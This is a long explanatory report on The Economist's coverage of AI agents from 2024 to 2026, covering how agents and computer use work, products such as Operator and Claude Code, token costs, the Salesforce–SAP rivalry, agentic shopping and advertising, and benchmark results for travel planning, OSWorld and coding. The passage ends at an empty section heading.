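# The Economist's coverage of AI agents and autonomous AI systems, 2024–2025

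## What are AI agents, and how did The Economist cover them?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a website, filling in a form or running code, with little human direction. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce output piece by piece, choosing among likely continuations. Developers turn the model into an agent by giving it tools and a goal. The Economist, a weekly newspaper based in London, covered agents through 2024 and 2025, as they went from stage demonstrations to products that anyone could download.

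Chatbots and agents run on the same kind of model, but an agent does some or all of the work that a chatbot leaves to the user. If a user asks about flights to New York, a chatbot replies with text, and the user then has to open the airline's site, compare the fares and type in the passport number. In *The next version of the web will be built for machines, not humans* (2025), The Economist attributed the difference to tools, which let an LLM "perform tasks, not just generate text".

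The industry is looser with the word. As the Associated Press observed in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Beyond chatbots to agent AI workers* (2025), what makes a product "agentic" depends on who is selling it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, called the term "notoriously vague" and quoted the definition that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just given on video: "You give them a task and they go off and do it." (How far off they have to go before they count is anyone's guess.)

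The Economist's usage shifted too. *Today's AI models are impressive. Teams of them will be formidable* (2024) called both GPT-4o, OpenAI's new talking model, and Project Astra, an early assistant from Google, "AI agents". It said that either could probably list restaurants and museums to match pictures of food or art that a user liked, but would disappoint anyone who wanted a whole trip to Berlin arranged, with the sights in order and the right train tickets between them. Under the December 2025 definition, a program that only lists restaurants is a chatbot, even if it accepts pictures. The later, stricter definition is more useful because most of the economic promise and most of the special danger of agents come from the actions they take.

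### How an agent works

An agent runs in a cycle that starts when the user states a goal. The model writes a plan and outputs a first action in a format that other software can execute. That software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, the text and images that the model takes as input. The model then outputs the next action, and the cycle repeats until its output marks the task as finished or requests something from the user. The model only produces text, and ordinary software clicks, sends and pays by treating certain pieces of that text as commands.

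*The next version of the web will be built for machines, not humans* uses the example of a trip from London to New York. Suppose the traveler has £1,200 for a flight and four nights in a hotel. The neatest way for a model to arrange this is through each company's application programming interface (API), a set of requests that one program can send to another. The model might start with the flight, because it fixes the dates. It sends an airline's API a request for one passenger from London to New York on a given day, and the API returns a list of flights and fares. If the cheapest costs £700, the model then searches for hotels at up to £125 a night. If it finds none, it may try flights a day earlier, which a fixed script wouldn't do unless its programmer had foreseen the problem. Once there are a few workable combinations, the traveler picks one and the model makes the bookings.

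Every API has its own quirks and its own manual. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to get round this. An airline that wants agents as customers can run an MCP server, and an agent can query that server for a list of what the system does, such as booking a flight or issuing a refund, without anyone writing special code to connect the two. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, told The Economist that the idea came up while the firm was linking Claude to services such as Gmail. In The Economist's trip example, one agent passes the flights, hotels and cars to specialized agents. This is a multi-agent system, in which several agents divide a task and exchange messages. Google has proposed a separate protocol, A2A, for those messages.

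Plenty of websites offer agents neither an API nor an MCP server. Computer use is the way round that: the agent operates the same page a person would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) sets out the loop for the model behind the company's first such product. For the flight to New York it would go roughly like this:

1. The software takes a screenshot of the airline's home page and adds it to the model's context, next to any earlier screenshots and actions.
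2. The model writes a line or two of reasoning (the departure box is empty, so that comes first) and outputs a click at a particular point on the screen.
3. The software moves a virtual mouse to that point and clicks.
4. A new screenshot shows a cursor in the box, and the model outputs the typing of "London".
5. The next screenshot shows a menu of London airports, which calls for another click.

The loop continues through dates, fares and seats until the model ends the task or the page requires something only the traveler should supply. OpenAI trained its model to stop and ask for the user's confirmation at sensitive points, such as entering login details.

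Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes how the company trained Claude to count the pixels, vertically and horizontally, that the cursor must move to reach the right point on the screen. Without that skill, the model had difficulty giving mouse commands. The training used just a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and Anthropic's researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Claude views the screen as a series of screenshots, which Anthropic compares to a flipbook, so it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between two of them.

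An API returns exact data in one step, while computer use may need ten, and the agent could click on the wrong thing at any of them. The advantage of computer use is that it works, in principle, on any page that a person can use. Anthropic said that developers, who had so far made tools to fit the model, could now make the model fit the tools. The Economist's December 2025 article was mostly about the opposite approach, rebuilding the web to suit agents. The two approaches are compatible, and by then OpenAI was selling a product that did both.

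### The products of 2024 and 2025

When The Economist wrote about the trip to Berlin, in May 2024, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released an agent that could operate a browser.

Anthropic moved first, releasing computer use as a public beta on 22 October 2024 in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*. The beta was for developers, who reached the model through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's or Google's cloud service and had to supply the computer themselves, as Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. Companies such as Replit and DoorDash were already trying it on tasks that took dozens, sometimes hundreds, of steps. Anthropic said the feature was "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and it recommended that developers start with low-risk tasks.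 While Anthropic was filming its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In another session, it clicked away from a coding demo and opened photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

OpenAI released Operator three months later, on 23 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it was available only to American subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan. It ran in its own cloud browser, so users had nothing to set up. It could fill out forms, order groceries and make memes. It handed control back to the user for logins, payments and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out), and OpenAI had trained it to decline banking transactions. It struggled with slideshows and calendars. Reporters at Axios were unimpressed, pointing out in *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025)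 that every demo showed something people could already do easily without an agent. That was a fair criticism of the demos but a weaker one of the method, since clicking through a grocery order takes much the same skill as clicking through a company's expenses system.

Coding agents, which write, run and correct software, mostly don't need screenshots, because programmers' tools already accept typed commands. Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025, the date of Willison's note *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). Anthropic called it a limited research preview for developers in its announcement, also titled *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. A developer typed a request into a terminal, a window for text commands, and the program could search the project's files, edit them, write and run tests, and send the result to GitHub, a website that stores code. Anthropic reported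 that in early tests Claude Code finished in a single pass some tasks that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand.

OpenAI released a similar terminal program, Codex CLI, in April 2025, and a more ambitious agent, Codex, on 16 May. *Introducing Codex* (2025) described it as an agent that worked in the cloud on many tasks at once, each in an isolated environment with its own copy of the customer's code. A task took between one and 30 minutes. At launch the agent had no internet access while it worked, and users couldn't redirect it mid-task. OpenAI told users to check all of the agent's code themselves before using it. Pro subscribers and corporate customers got Codex first, and subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got it on 3 June.

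Agent-powered browsers arrived in the second half of 2025. Perplexity, a startup best known for a search engine that answers in sentences, released Comet on 9 July. According to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month* (2025), users could ask an assistant in a sidebar to send an email or buy a product. At first, Comet was available only to subscribers to Perplexity's most expensive plan and some people on a waiting list. The company made it free for everyone on 2 October, as PPC Land reported in *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost* (2025).

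On 17 July OpenAI merged Operator with deep research, its tool for compiling reports from many web pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the combined program had a visual browser that worked by clicking, a text-only browser, a terminal and direct access to APIs. It could therefore handle the trip to New York through an API if one existed, and otherwise use screenshots. Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month and other paying users got 40. At launch, the service was not yet available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

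Anthropic was slower with browsers. Its *Claude in Chrome release notes* record a Chrome extension that went to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan on 26 August and to 10,000 on 16 September. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) followed on 21 October. Atlas was a free browser for Mac computers with ChatGPT built in, but only Plus, Pro and Business customers could switch on the agent, which could not download files or install extensions. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as Atlas's last day and moved its functions into ChatGPT and Codex.

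Within a year, then, the price of admission had fallen from knowing how to program, to $200 a month, to nothing.

### Which articles speak for the paper

Almost nothing in The Economist carries a byline. Whether a statement represents the publication's own view depends more on the kind of article it appears in than on the lack of a named author.

Leaders, the editorials near the front of each issue, argue for The Economist's own views, including any policies they recommend. News reports sit further back, in sections such as Business and Science & technology. The paper vouches for the facts in a report and the judgments made in its own voice, but not for the opinions of the people quoted. The line about the disappointing trip to Berlin is the paper's own judgment. The prediction in the December 2025 report that agents could use the web "hundreds or thousands" of times more than people do is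 that of Parag Agrawal, the founder of a startup called Parallel Web Systems.

Columns carry the paper's authority more loosely than leaders do. Schumpeter, on business, and Free exchange, on economics, are unsigned and appear under a standing title, and each lets one writer make an argument. By Invitation publishes guest essays, which outsiders sign and are solely responsible for. On podcasts such as Babbage, the paper's show on science and technology, hosts and guests speak under their own names.

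### A dated guide to the coverage

The first and last articles in this list are Science & technology reports, one published before any of the products above and the other after all of them. In September 2025 The Economist ran a guest essay, a report and a leader on the dangers, but only the leader states the paper's official position.

- May 2024, report: *Today's AI models are impressive. Teams of them will be formidable*, on what LLMs can do in groups (the print headline was "Two bots are better than one").
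- Spring 2024, Business reports: "Will chatbots eat India's IT industry?" and "Does Perplexity's 'answer engine' threaten Google?", both on The Economist's *Artificial intelligence* topic page at the time, and both about chatbots in markets that agents would later enter.
- September 2025, By Invitation: "AI agents are coming for your privacy, warns Meredith Whittaker", by the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.
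- September 2025, report: "Why AI systems may never be secure, and what to do about it", on the security of LLMs.
- September 2025, leader: "How to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'", which takes its title from Willison's name for the combination of untrusted content, private data and a channel to the outside world in one AI system.
- December 2025, report: *The next version of the web will be built for machines, not humans*, on the protocols, browsers and business models of a web that agents use on people's behalf.

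## What economic gains did the paper expect from agents, and who would capture them?

Ordinary software is expensive to write, but serving one more customer costs almost nothing. LLMs are different because every answer uses computing power. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer a query, costs more with each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes.

"OpenAI's latest model will change the economics of software", published in January 2025, argued that the newest models had made this cost much harder to ignore. The headline referred to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had demonstrated the month before. o3 writes out long stretches of intermediate work before it answers, and its answers tend to improve as it writes more. Each good answer therefore costs more than a quick one, and the model's maker has to find customers who will pay the difference. The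 hope was that they would pay for agents. Many people seem unlikely to spend hundreds of dollars a month on a cleverer chatbot, but customers can weigh the price of a program that finishes a job against the wages of whoever does that job now.

### What did o3 cost?

The article's central calculation came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for LLMs. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind it, ran o3 at two levels of computing. At the lower level, 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each. The higher level took 172 times as much computing, so each puzzle cost roughly $3,000. The foundation had also paid people to try the puzzles, and a person would do one for about $5, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

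The multiplication is correct, but the 172 doesn't quite match the puzzles it is applied to. ARC Prize's token counts show that o3 used 111 million tokens on the 400 public puzzles at the lower level and 9.5 billion at the higher one, only 86 times as many. The 172 comes from a separate set of 100 semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize uses to catch models that have merely memorized answers. The $6,677 implies a price of about $60 per million tokens, so the higher level cost $1,425 per public puzzle and $3,420 per semi-private one. The $3,000 estimate was therefore about twice the actual cost for the public set and slightly too low for the semi-private set.

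That looks fairly reasonable next to the estimates that followed. OpenAI hadn't yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize used another model's price. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, then the most expensive model in the industry, and its estimate rose tenfold. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* and Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way way more than you think*, reported the new figure. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which reversed most of the increase.

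The table below shows the tokens used in the big run (about 24 million for each public puzzle and 57 million for each semi-private one) multiplied by each price. The last row uses OpenAI's price for o3 output from June 2025.

| Price | Per million tokens | Cost of a public puzzle | Cost of a semi-private puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2024 | $60 | $1,425 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro's price, March 2025 | $600 | $14,250 | $34,200 |
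| o3-pro's price, December 2025 | $80 | $1,900 | $4,560 |
| o3's own price, from June 2025 | $8 | $190 | $456 |

The cost varies by a factor of 75 even though the tokens are the same in every row. None of these figures measures what OpenAI spent on chips and electricity, which the company hadn't disclosed.

The last row is also hypothetical, because nobody could buy that run. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the o3 that went on sale in April 2025 was a different model, with less computing available for each answer. It solved 41% of the semi-private puzzles on its low setting and 53% on medium, while the December version had solved 76% and 88%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the test, the medium setting cost $2.52 a puzzle and solved 2.9% of them. That works out at about $87 for each correct answer, which is the more relevant figure for anyone who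 wants to replace paid work with an agent.

### Who pays the higher prices?

Prices per token fell quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, for "the very same model" (Willison, 2025). An OpenAI employee credited optimization work. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported another 80% cut in July 2026, which brought the cheapest version of GPT-5.6 down to $1.20 per million output tokens three weeks after its release. OpenAI again cited efficiency, but Axios pointed out that competition from cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights was putting pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. This is a problem for the January argument, because a model maker can't count on high prices if a rival sells something nearly as good for much less. In that case, a good part of the gain goes to customers.

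The article also included a forecast of a $2,000 monthly fee. The most expensive plan listed in OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* costs a quarter of that, $500 a month. OpenAI introduced it on 29 September 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, reported that the company would also halve the usage included in its $200 plan from 30 October. OpenAI said the smaller allowance reflected "increasingly efficient models", but it is unclear whether subscribers will get as much done as before.

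The $2,000 figure did appear in corporate spending. Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025, and within four months they had spent the company's entire 2026 budget for AI tools. Huxiu's *Uber工程师过度使用AI编程工具导致4个月耗尽全年预算* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, put the cost at $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. It estimated a total of roughly $24m over the four months, assuming 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month each. Uber badly underestimated the cost, but even a full year at that pace would come to only about 2% of the $3.4bn it spent on research and development in 2025.

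Other companies have paid far more per head. The heaviest corporate users in an index compiled by Ramp were spending around $7,500 per employee per month, according to Landymore (2026) in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, citing Axios, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that computing cost "far beyond" what the employees on Catanzaro's team did. The Economist returned to the subject in June 2026 with a report on companies scrambling to curb these costs, in which an unnamed technology executive predicted "an absolute nightmare".

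The paper's basic claim, that agents would get customers to pay much more for AI, has held up rather well. Customers spend more because they use more tokens, even though the price of each token has kept falling. That doesn't show whether the model makers profit. Landymore argued in June 2026 that they were in effect subsidizing their customers and that tokens might never be so cheap again. OpenAI instead cut its price six weeks later, though the cut doesn't show whether the old price covered its costs.

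### Why did agents turn Salesforce and SAP into rivals?

Businesses tend to buy AI from the companies that already run their software, and rarely buy a model on its own. The Economist looked at two of these suppliers in a June 2025 column, which the Australian news site The Nightly reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence triggers battle of corporate IT giants*.

Salesforce dominates customer-relationship management (CRM), the software that sales and service staff use to deal with clients. SAP more or less invented enterprise resource planning (ERP), which does the same for finances, supply chains and other back-office work. Perhaps nine in ten Fortune 500 companies use Salesforce, and the same share use SAP. For years this caused no trouble, because a company could use Salesforce in the front office and SAP in the back office.

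Agents upset the arrangement because companies want to give them jobs that require both CRM and ERP systems. Suppose a customer complains to a tire manufacturer about a late order. An agent that can only read the CRM system can find the customer's past complaints and draft an apology. To resolve the complaint, it also has to use the ERP system to check the warehouse, find out whether another plant has the tires, and perhaps take 10% off the invoice. An agent with access to both systems can do all of this, and the employee who supervises it needs only one screen. "It's one user experience," as Irfan Khan, SAP's data chief, told the paper. Salesforce and SAP each want to control that screen, which The Economist thought would be very profitable.

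The strategies of SAP and Salesforce looked similar. Each had bought companies in or near the other's market, partly to bring more of its clients' data into its own systems. Both rented computing from the big cloud companies, and together they spent just $300m–400m a quarter on capital, while Oracle, which was building its own computing capacity, spent nearly $6bn. Both were also adding agents. SAP had teamed up with Databricks, an AI startup, to help its Joule agents work with data from outside SAP's systems. Salesforce had agreed to pay $8bn for Informatica, whose tools combine data from different sources, to make its own agent product, Agentforce, more useful beyond the front office.

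Investors preferred SAP. Its systems hold more kinds of data, which is notoriously hard to extract with other companies' software. The Economist observed that this annoys clients but also encourages them to run everything within SAP. If that's right, SAP could collect much of the gain from agents without making the best ones.

The column was more doubtful about Salesforce. The launch of Agentforce had fueled a rally that added more than $120bn to the company's market value between June and early December 2024, taking it to a record $352bn. By June 2025 the shares had fallen by nearly 30%, wiping out about $100bn and most of the rally, and analysts were wondering whether Agentforce could make real money.

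The paper did not think SAP was safe either. Gartner, a research firm, estimated that SAP's share of the ERP market fell from 21% to 14% between 2020 and 2024, while Salesforce kept its 20% of the CRM market. Microsoft, which has its own cloud and AI, was moving into both markets.

### How would agents shop?

The column assumed that data would stay hard to move, but the December 2025 report *The next version of the web will be built for machines* described protocols designed to let agents work across systems. In the report's example of a trip from London to New York, agents use Google's A2A to divide the work and Anthropic's MCP to deal with the airlines and hotels.

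Under A2A, agents advertise their abilities. The trip agent that takes the traveler's order negotiates with them over which will look for flights, which for hotels and which for a car. Each one collects offers from companies' MCP servers and sends them to the trip agent, which draws up the itineraries.

Somebody could steer the sale at each of those handovers. The trip agent might choose a flight agent from the same company, or the flight agent might contact only airlines that pay a commission. Laurie Voss of Arize AI, a startup, told The Economist that companies were in a "landrush" to set the standards, because the most popular protocol would favor its backers' tools.

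On 9 December, two days before the article's date, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others announced the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts open standards under the Linux Foundation. According to ForkLog's *The Economist charts the rise of an agentic AI web*, Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents that work on code, and the payments company Block contributed Goose, its agent platform. SAP joined too. A shared standard makes it less likely that anyone will get rich from owning the protocol, but companies with valuable data, such as SAP or an airline, can still decide how much of it agents can access.

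Microsoft's contribution to the agentic web was NLWeb, which lets visitors ask a website questions in ordinary sentences, for example about vacations with three children, instead of clicking through menus. A site that installs NLWeb also becomes an MCP server, so agents can use it too.

### What happens to advertising?

The Economist reported that Alphabet, Google's owner, and Meta together expected to earn nearly half a trillion dollars a year from advertising, more than 80% of their revenues. Advertisers pay for human attention, which an agent comparing fares for someone cannot offer. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested to the paper that marketers might have to pitch to "agent attention". The Economist said they could use much the same tactics as now, including paying for a higher ranking.

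That last possibility deserves more suspicion than The Economist gave it. A traveler can scroll past a hotel labelled as sponsored in search results, but can't tell that a hotel chain paid for its place in an agent's itineraries unless the agent's owner discloses it.

Retailers had a different worry, that agents would come between them and their customers. Since September 2025 OpenAI had let users buy from selected websites inside ChatGPT, and browsers such as Perplexity's could shop on sites that hadn't agreed to it. In November Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that it broke Amazon's terms of service by failing to disclose when its browser, rather than a person, was shopping. Airbnb declined to connect to ChatGPT, saying the feature wasn't "quite ready". Both companies also had a commercial reason to resist. If customers deal with somebody else's agent, Amazon and Airbnb risk becoming suppliers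 that the agent can swap for a cheaper one.

In September 2026 Meta, one of the two companies with the most to lose from agents' threat to advertising, released the most popular agent. Muse, a personal assistant that can buy things, soon became the top free iPhone app in America. Meta's shares rose by 11%, according to Battelle (2026), whose post *Get An Agent Who Works For You* urges readers not to use Muse. Battelle objects that the biggest consumer technology companies make money by gathering people's attention, purchases and device use and turning them into advertising products, so an agent from any of them works for someone other than its user. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, saw the same conflict, arguing that a digital butler that works ends up "standing between you and everything you buy".

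Commentators disagree about whether such agents need to do the buying. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, took Muse's success as a sign that consumers want agents to make purchases, and warned that retailers may not want agents on their sites. Thompson (2026), in *Agentic Commerce and Cart Construction*, thinks the purchase "isn't the point", and sees both the value and Meta's big opportunity in a partner that solves a problem and fills the cart. Retailers could accept that more easily, since they might keep the checkout. But advertisers pay to influence what goes into the cart, so Meta would still capture the most valuable part.

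The Economist covered the new assistants in an October 2026 Business report, which The Straits Times reprinted as *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026). It said that Siri, which Apple bought in 2010, had turned out "disappointingly moronic", but that the era of personal agents "may at last have arrived" with Muse and a rival from a startup called Instinct. It cautioned that these agents would first have to prove safe for users and helpful for businesses. A week later M.G. Siegler (2026), a technology writer whom The Economist had interviewed for the piece, reported in *Profoundly Proactive* that Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, but that most people "have absolutely no idea what to do with" such assistants. The downloads show curiosity, but sales figures are needed to show that agents have changed how people shop.

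One prediction from December 2025 came true quickly. Parag Agrawal, a startup founder, told the paper that the web would shift from "pull", where people start every action, to "push", where agents set up meetings or flag research without being asked. In September 2026 OpenAI launched agents that can "take on ongoing responsibilities" (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026) for a service with 1.2 billion weekly users.

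### What have companies gained so far?

Digiday's *The Economist prepares for a two‑track internet* reports that The Economist Group is testing plain versions of some of its pages for agents, with text arranged as questions and answers and no carousels or feature art. The trial covers only material outside the paywall, mainly marketing copy and sales pages for corporate clients, because a growing share of those clients start their search with a chatbot. Opening its journalism to agents would be riskier, because a user whose agent can read and summarize the articles has less reason to subscribe. Alessandro De Zanche, a media consultant, told Digiday that every quality publisher would end up building agent-readable pages, but called them a "defensive baseline". By that reasoning, The Economist Group will spend money to avoid a loss and gain little advantage over competitors who do the same.

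The benefits sound larger inside the company. Josh Muncke, who runs its generative AI work, said that a small team with AI tools had finished an app for Apple's in-car system five months ahead of schedule, and that the group had more than doubled its "technology velocity". The improvement the previous year was 8%. An attempt to turn the 300-page house style guide into an automatic copy checker went less well, and the group has paused it. Technology velocity doesn't measure revenue, however. De Zanche responded that the saved months count as a gain if they go into products that keep subscribers, but that the return is an "illusion" if the company only does the same things faster.

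Uber had the same difficulty on a larger scale. It knew what its agents cost, but a senior executive said they weren't producing clear productivity gains to match, as Landymore reported in June 2026. Soon afterward, the company capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month, which suggests it wasn't confident that every extra dollar of tokens brought in more than a dollar. The agents may still pay for themselves overall, since the first few hundred dollars could go to work valuable enough to make up for low returns on the rest.

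Some evidence suggests that much of the spending was of the second sort. Amazon ranked employees on a leaderboard by how many tokens they used, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. Both companies have since dropped their leaderboards. An engineer who uses tokens just to move up a ranking raises Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue without producing anything the employer can sell.

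## How well did the paper say agents worked, above all at coding?

In May 2024 The Economist judged that agents did not work very well on their own. *Today's AI models are impressive. Teams of them will be formidable* warned that a single model would disappoint anyone who wanted it to plan a trip to Berlin, and its headline presented teams of models as the remedy.

Research from that February supports the warning. *TravelPlanner* (2024) had LLMs search travel databases and write multi-day plans that stayed within a traveler's budget and other limits. GPT-4-Turbo did best, producing an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, and the other models produced none. The models still did poorly when given all the information in advance. On the traveler's firm requirements, the best agent did worse than greedy search, a simple algorithm that takes whatever looks best at each step.

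### Did teams do better?

*AI Avengers*, The Digital Speaker's summary of the May 2024 article, cites evidence for using teams of agents. Two chatbots in dialogue had solved math problems more accurately than one, and three agents had defused virtual bombs in an experiment funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) describes the bomb game, in which agents called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie explored five connected rooms containing five bombs. Each bomb needed one to three cuts in the right color order, and each agent carried wire cutters in only two of the three colors. An agent saw only its own room, and learned what its teammates had found only if they sent a message. The team had 30 rounds, and in each one an agent could move, inspect a bomb or make a cut. The team earned 10 points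 for each correct stage, up to 90.

| Team | Average score | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 38 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4 with written notes | 90 | 12.3 |
| Agents trained on this game | 90 | 11 |
| Planning program with full information | 90 | 6 |

GPT-3.5 agents did barely better than chance. GPT-4 agents defused every bomb, and one of them, Alpha, took charge and assigned jobs without being told to. But the experiment ran only three trials per team and had no lone agent for comparison, so it shows that GPT-4 agents could cooperate but not whether they did better than one agent would alone. The biggest gain in speed came when the researchers had each agent keep a short written record of what it believed about the rooms and bombs, which a single agent could also do. With these records, the team finished in less than half the rounds.

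The messages also spread mistakes. Alpha might announce that it was moving to Room 8 even though no hallway led there, and Charlie could then assume that Alpha knew what was in the room. Li and colleagues warned that such errors could quickly leave a whole team with false beliefs. According to The Digital Speaker, The Economist's article included a similar caveat that teams could get stuck in loops or settle on illogical solutions.

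### Why are long tasks hard?

As an illustration, suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, and one failure ruins the result. The agent then finishes the task 0.95^20 of the time, or about 36%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent finishes about 82% of 20-step tasks but only about 8% of 250-step tasks.

An agent finishes many more tasks if it checks each step and retries once when it finds a mistake. If the checks catch every mistake, a step that succeeds 95% of the time on each attempt fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, and the agent finishes 95% of its 20-step tasks. If the checks catch four mistakes in five, it finishes 79%.

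But real mistakes are rarely so independent. An agent that misread the request will probably misread it again on a second try, and a checking agent that runs on the same model may miss the error. Some steps, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket, also allow no second try.

Fortune (2025) reported that companies were giving each step of a job to a different agent, sometimes with another to check the work. It said this could help but sometimes made automation too expensive to be worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that a team of Claude agents beat a single one by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, using 3.75 times as many tokens. Some of that gain therefore comes from extra computing, although Epoch AI argues that one agent would struggle to use so many tokens in a single context.

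More agents don't always help, either. Engelland (2026) found in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* that accuracy peaked early and then fell as the team grew. Anthropic tested swarms of agents by having them build a fantasy game, and found coordination much harder when agents depended on one another's work. The Economist's headline was accurate for jobs that split neatly, such as researching ten hotels at once, but too optimistic for jobs in which every part affects the others.

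### Could an agent plan the trip now?

By July 2026 the best agents could plan a decent trip, but not reliably. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 agents on a made-up but consistent world of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. A plan passed only if every part was right. GPT-5.6, the best agent, produced passing plans for 46.2% of the 533 solvable trips, and the median agent did so for 6.6%.

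GPT-5.6 mostly failed on needs the traveler hadn't stated, such as the facilities a family with children requires. It met these needs in 46.3% of the trips where they applied, and each of the other requirements at least 86.7% of the time. The researchers had fixed in advance which facilities each kind of traveler needs, so an agent could fail by making a different but sensible guess. Even so, budgets and routes, which the models of 2024 couldn't handle, are no longer the main problem.

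Scores for computer use have risen even faster. OSWorld, the usual test, has 369 tasks in desktop programs and websites. People completed 72.36% of them in the original study and the best early model 12.24%, according to Steel.dev. GReverse reports that Claude scored 14.9% when Anthropic launched computer use in October 2024, 28.0% in February 2025 and 72.5% in February 2026. In August 2026 Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top system at 90.2%. Small differences between scores mean little because the test's versions and step limits vary, but that variation can't explain a rise from 15% to 86%. An article from late 2024 that calls computer use clumsy was fair when it was published, but it is no guide to how well agents work now.

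The newer version of the test is much harder. Its tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, up from fewer than 30, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that people need a median of about 1.6 hours for each task. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents in June 2026 lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checking their work, but no longer had trouble with clicking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on the tasks that need no internet access, at roughly 40 minutes a task. That score includes credit for partly finished work, so it isn't the share of tasks the model completed.

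### Why is coding the exception?

In September 2024, five months before Anthropic released Claude Code, The Economist reported that most companies' efforts with generative AI had "yielded little", but that programming was an exception. It said about two-fifths of developers already used the technology. (Everest Group's *AI and Globalization Are Shaking up Software Developers' World* reprints the passage.)

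Coding suits agents because they can run the code they write. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test within seconds, the error message goes into the model's context, and the model tries again. If the new version is worse, the agent can restore the old one. Coding therefore allows the easy checks and harmless retries included in the calculation above. An error in a travel itinerary, by contrast, may go unnoticed until the traveler reaches the wrong station. Automatic tests also help in training, because a developer can reward a model for code that passes them without asking a person to grade it.

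But a test covers only what somebody thought to test. This matters most for vibe coding, in which people describe a program in plain language and accept the code with little or no reading. Andrew Palmer, who hosts the paper's management podcast, tried it in 2025. The blurb for The Economist's *Boss Class 2. Feeling the vibe* compares the feeling to performing magic and asks whether it is "good news or a disaster waiting to happen". Both seem possible. A bug in a payroll system is much worse than the same bug in a manager's private to-do list, and someone who can't read the code will have trouble telling which kind of program is safe to vibe-code.

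By March 2026 the paper was reporting a different limit. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Some more slow take-off, driven by start-ups* quotes, Atul Soneja, chief operating officer of the Indian IT firm Tech Mahindra, said that the big gains came only in "greenfield" projects, which start from scratch with a clean design. AI is far harder to use on "brownfield" systems, which have old code, poor documentation and several programs that must all keep running. Executives told the paper that clients often ended up hiring as many outsourced coders as before.

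Soneja's company makes money from such systems and so has a reason to say this, but the argument makes sense. If nobody wrote down what a 20-year-old billing program is supposed to do, neither the agent nor its tests can distinguish a bug from a rule that some customer relies on.

Rewriting an old program in a newer language may be easier than most brownfield work, because engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the results. They can't check their work that way when they change what an undocumented system does while six others depend on it. Agents are at least improving at related work. On OpenAI's internal database-migration tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9%, up from 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

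### Do agents make programmers faster?

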